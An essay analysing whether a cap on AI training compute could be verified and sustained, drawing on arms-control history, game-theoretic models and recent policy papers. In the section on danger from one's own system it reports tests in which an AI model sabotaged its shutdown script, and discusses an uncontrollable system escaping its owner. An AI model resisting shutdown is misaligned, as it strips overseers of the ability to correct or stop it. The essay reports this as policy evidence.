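Most weapons are related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone does not rule out a limit. Whether a limit is feasible depends more on how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and on how widely armies and businesses use the technology. If the two uses look alike, a rival needs inspectors, and if the technology is widely used, those inspectors will see a great deal besides what they came to check.

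| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties, the first without inspectors | Warships, tanks, combat aircraft: some treaties, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections of civilian plants | Satellites since the 1970s, drones, cyber weapons: no limits on numbers or types |

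Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they became easier to tell apart from space rockets. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 largely because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1972 missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from a few known sites, so SALT I needed no inspectors.

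Anti-satellite weapons were hard to limit because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The two governments held three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 without agreeing.

AI falls into the same category as satellites in this scheme, because the same chips can train a military model or a commercial one, and both armies and civilian businesses use AI widely. Some political scientists therefore expect limits on military AI to fail, and propose that states regulate behaviour, such as particular kinds of attack, instead of possession. The drawback is that a state could respond only after the damage was done.

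A compute cap avoids part of this difficulty because it applies to a run's size, whatever its purpose. A civilian run of 10^25 FLOP would break a limit of 10^24 just as a military one would. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, mention that the powers between the world wars could similarly have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. This would have made an illegal tank force slow to build and easy to detect, but the economy would have lost the benefits of cars and lorries.

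Compute has many civilian uses, so capping it could be expensive. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares a cap with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The CFC market was then worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock-market value of $4 trillion when he spoke. Because the first figure measures sales and the second a company's value, Scher put the real gap at only about thirtyfold. A limit on each training run would also leave most chips free to serve customers. Civilian use makes a cap more expensive and gives inspectors more legal activity to sort through, but it does not make a cap impossible.

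### Secrets that inspectors might learn

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely limit arms, even when both would save money by it, because inspection exposes weaknesses as well as cheating. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain this, because a state can always let inspectors in. A deal requires enough inspection to deter cheating but not so much that the rival can exploit what it learns, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. Daley builds on this explanation.

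One explanation for why the naval powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces is that battleships could be verified without inspectors. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary", since other countries would soon hear of a new battleship. Land and air forces would have required inspectors, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers and conscripts could fill an army quickly. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

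A government that kept inspectors out of a data centre might be protecting something other than an illegal training run, and other states could misread its refusal, as happened with Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security. The CIA had reportedly penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

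The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles found a way to reduce this risk. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. In later talks it proposed monitoring a single Soviet factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

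Compute may be a harder case, because a laboratory keeps its most valuable secrets on the machines that inspectors would want to check. Scher describes a method that might reveal less. It divides a data centre into groups of, say, 64 chips and limits the speed of the links between them. Groups that answer customers' questions barely need to communicate with each other, but groups training one large model must constantly exchange updates. Inspectors could check the links without seeing the model. Nobody has settled how large the groups or how slow the links should be, and better methods of distributed training could defeat the scheme.

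A third party could also inspect and report only whether each side had complied, if both sides trusted it and neither could plant spies in it. Without an arrangement like this, I expect secrecy to be a bigger obstacle to a compute cap than the difficulty of counting FLOP.

### Small violations and fast ones

A small violation could matter more under a compute cap than under a missile treaty. Exceeding New START's ceiling by one per cent would have meant about 15 extra warheads, which would not have changed the balance. But if a country had 2.9 million H100s, one per cent of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in both drafts, in 100 days. Slightly exceeding the limit on one run would do little harm by comparison. On the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, 10 per cent more compute adds about 0.016 points (0.168 × ln 1.1), which leading models gained in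 about eleven days.

Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model shows how closely a state must watch its rival. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the rival has no reason to cheat if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with being caught and punished, and S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war. With invented values of S = 1, G = 5 and k = 0.1, deterring an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success requires a detection rate of 33 per cent. If that chance doubles to 20 per cent, the required rate rises to 88 per cent.

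Training is fast, so p would be high for a state that already had the chips. The model also assumes that the other side learns of a success at once, because a newly armed state would want to use its strength in bargaining. But a government could keep a finished AI model secret, which would make detection during training even more important.

Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since one hidden weapon matters less when both sides have many. For the same reason, a compute cap that leaves both countries with capable models should need less monitoring than a complete ban. But this advantage disappears if a single large run could produce a system far more powerful than anything below the cap, as advocates of a cap fear. In that case, periodic sampling of the kind New START used would be too weak, and monitors would have to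 watch large groups of chips continuously.

### Negotiations slower than the technology

The CFE talks took 20 months, and START I took about nine years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a compute limit chosen on the first day of talks would be about six times too high after 20 months and almost 20,000 times too high after nine years.

Negotiators who act early may also misjudge how a technology will develop. Lamberth and Scharre note that before the First World War the European powers banned only poison gas delivered by projectiles. Germany then released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Some other early bans have worked, including those on blinding lasers and on placing nuclear weapons in space, partly because armed forces did not yet depend on the weapons. This is a reason to limit models larger than any now in use, before companies and armies rely on them.

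Political openings may also close before the technical work is finished. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. Governments could develop monitoring methods before such an opening and leave the exact FLOP limit until the end of the talks. The pace of AI is therefore a strong argument against a treaty limit that can be changed only through another ratification, but a weaker one against a cap that officials can adjust.

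### Danger from one's own system

A nuclear weapon threatens its owner's enemies, but Scher argues that a superintelligent system nobody could control would threaten its owner too. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to cheat on a compute cap, which would make it easier to sustain than a limit on missiles.

The formula above shows how much the belief could matter. Suppose a successful cheater still gains 5 but faces a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, with a loss of 20. Its expected gain falls to 2.5 (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20). With a 20 per cent chance of success, the required detection rate drops from 88 per cent to 25 per cent.

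Governments would have to share the belief, but Scher acknowledges that people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear or chemical weapons. The government most confident that it could control the result would probably be the most tempted to cheat.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose a treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, but they accept part of the case for one. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The tests were contrived, but Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of the most advanced systems is very important. They want the United States to do this by denying technology to its rivals while moving as fast as possible itself. This approach would not protect Americans from an American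 system that escaped control.

### Companies as owners

Governments build and guard nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this gives industry a much stronger role in AI safety than it had in arms control. McNamara adds that the US government may hesitate to restrict its companies for fear that they will lose their lead. A government that signed a compute cap would have to pass laws to bind its companies, and would face their lobbyists.

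Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons already accept international inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use these visits for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Chemical companies later pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets during inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

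Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites to be safer to inspect than military ones because they contain fewer defence secrets. AI laboratories that work for armed forces would be an exception. Private ownership makes a cap harder to pass into law but does little harm to a treaty's methods.

### Where compute is easier to limit

The supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated than the supply of warships was. Scher speculatively estimates that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential to the work. Monitoring these factories would not account for chips already in use.

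Large data centres are easy to find from their power use, and companies often announce them. Lamberth and Scharre think that chip controls can work even if some chips escape them, because those chips matter only once a violator has assembled many of them. This argument is much weaker for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a few hundred chips can reach.

Unlike battleships, chips might also record their own use. A chip could report what work it had performed, or its owner could give inspectors enough information to repeat a small part of the work elsewhere and compare the results. Scher warns that current chips are not secure enough for the first method, because a government that owns them could tamper with them.

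Lamberth and Scharre suggest monitoring software continuously, or building the restriction into the hardware so that nobody can change it after an inspection. They note that continuous monitoring could cause false alarms, for example if an army made a harmless update just before a conflict. Recording how compute is used could eventually make it easier to verify than warheads, but this is not yet a reason to sign a treaty.

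### Whether China would comply

Dodge and Hochberg think that China would sign an AI treaty in order to cheat. American courts would enforce the rules on American companies, they argue, while the Communist Party would ignore them at home. China is also behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They compare the cheating they expect with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. NIPP (2026), another paper from the same think tank, adds that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

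The Soviet record partly supports them. Soviet forces largely kept to the numerical limits that satellites could check. Moscow broke some rules, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar, yet Washington kept observing the SALT II limits until late 1986. China signed none of the eight agreements, so they offer no direct evidence of how it would behave.

Coe and Vaynman argue that a state does not need to trust its rival if it can detect cheating quickly enough. Dodge and Hochberg reply that verification is almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. That is a strong objection to limiting how people use AI, but verifying a cap on training does not require knowing how anyone uses the finished model.

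The article's evidence about chips is more relevant. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. The article discloses that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part, though the cases come from news reports. Leaks like these would also weaken the article's preferred policy of strict export controls, which would require the United States and its allies to track the same chips without any help from China. According to the article, such controls could preserve the Western advantage for up to ten years.

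Scher wants governments to require owners to report their chips and foreign inspectors to check suspicious sites, so his plan does not rely on trust in China. He is confident that inspectors could find large data centres but unsure about small ones. He admits that it would be hard for Americans to confirm that Chinese citizens had handed over their chips, and that verifying a ban on research looks harder still. He accepts these weaknesses because he compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the safest course is to brake early.
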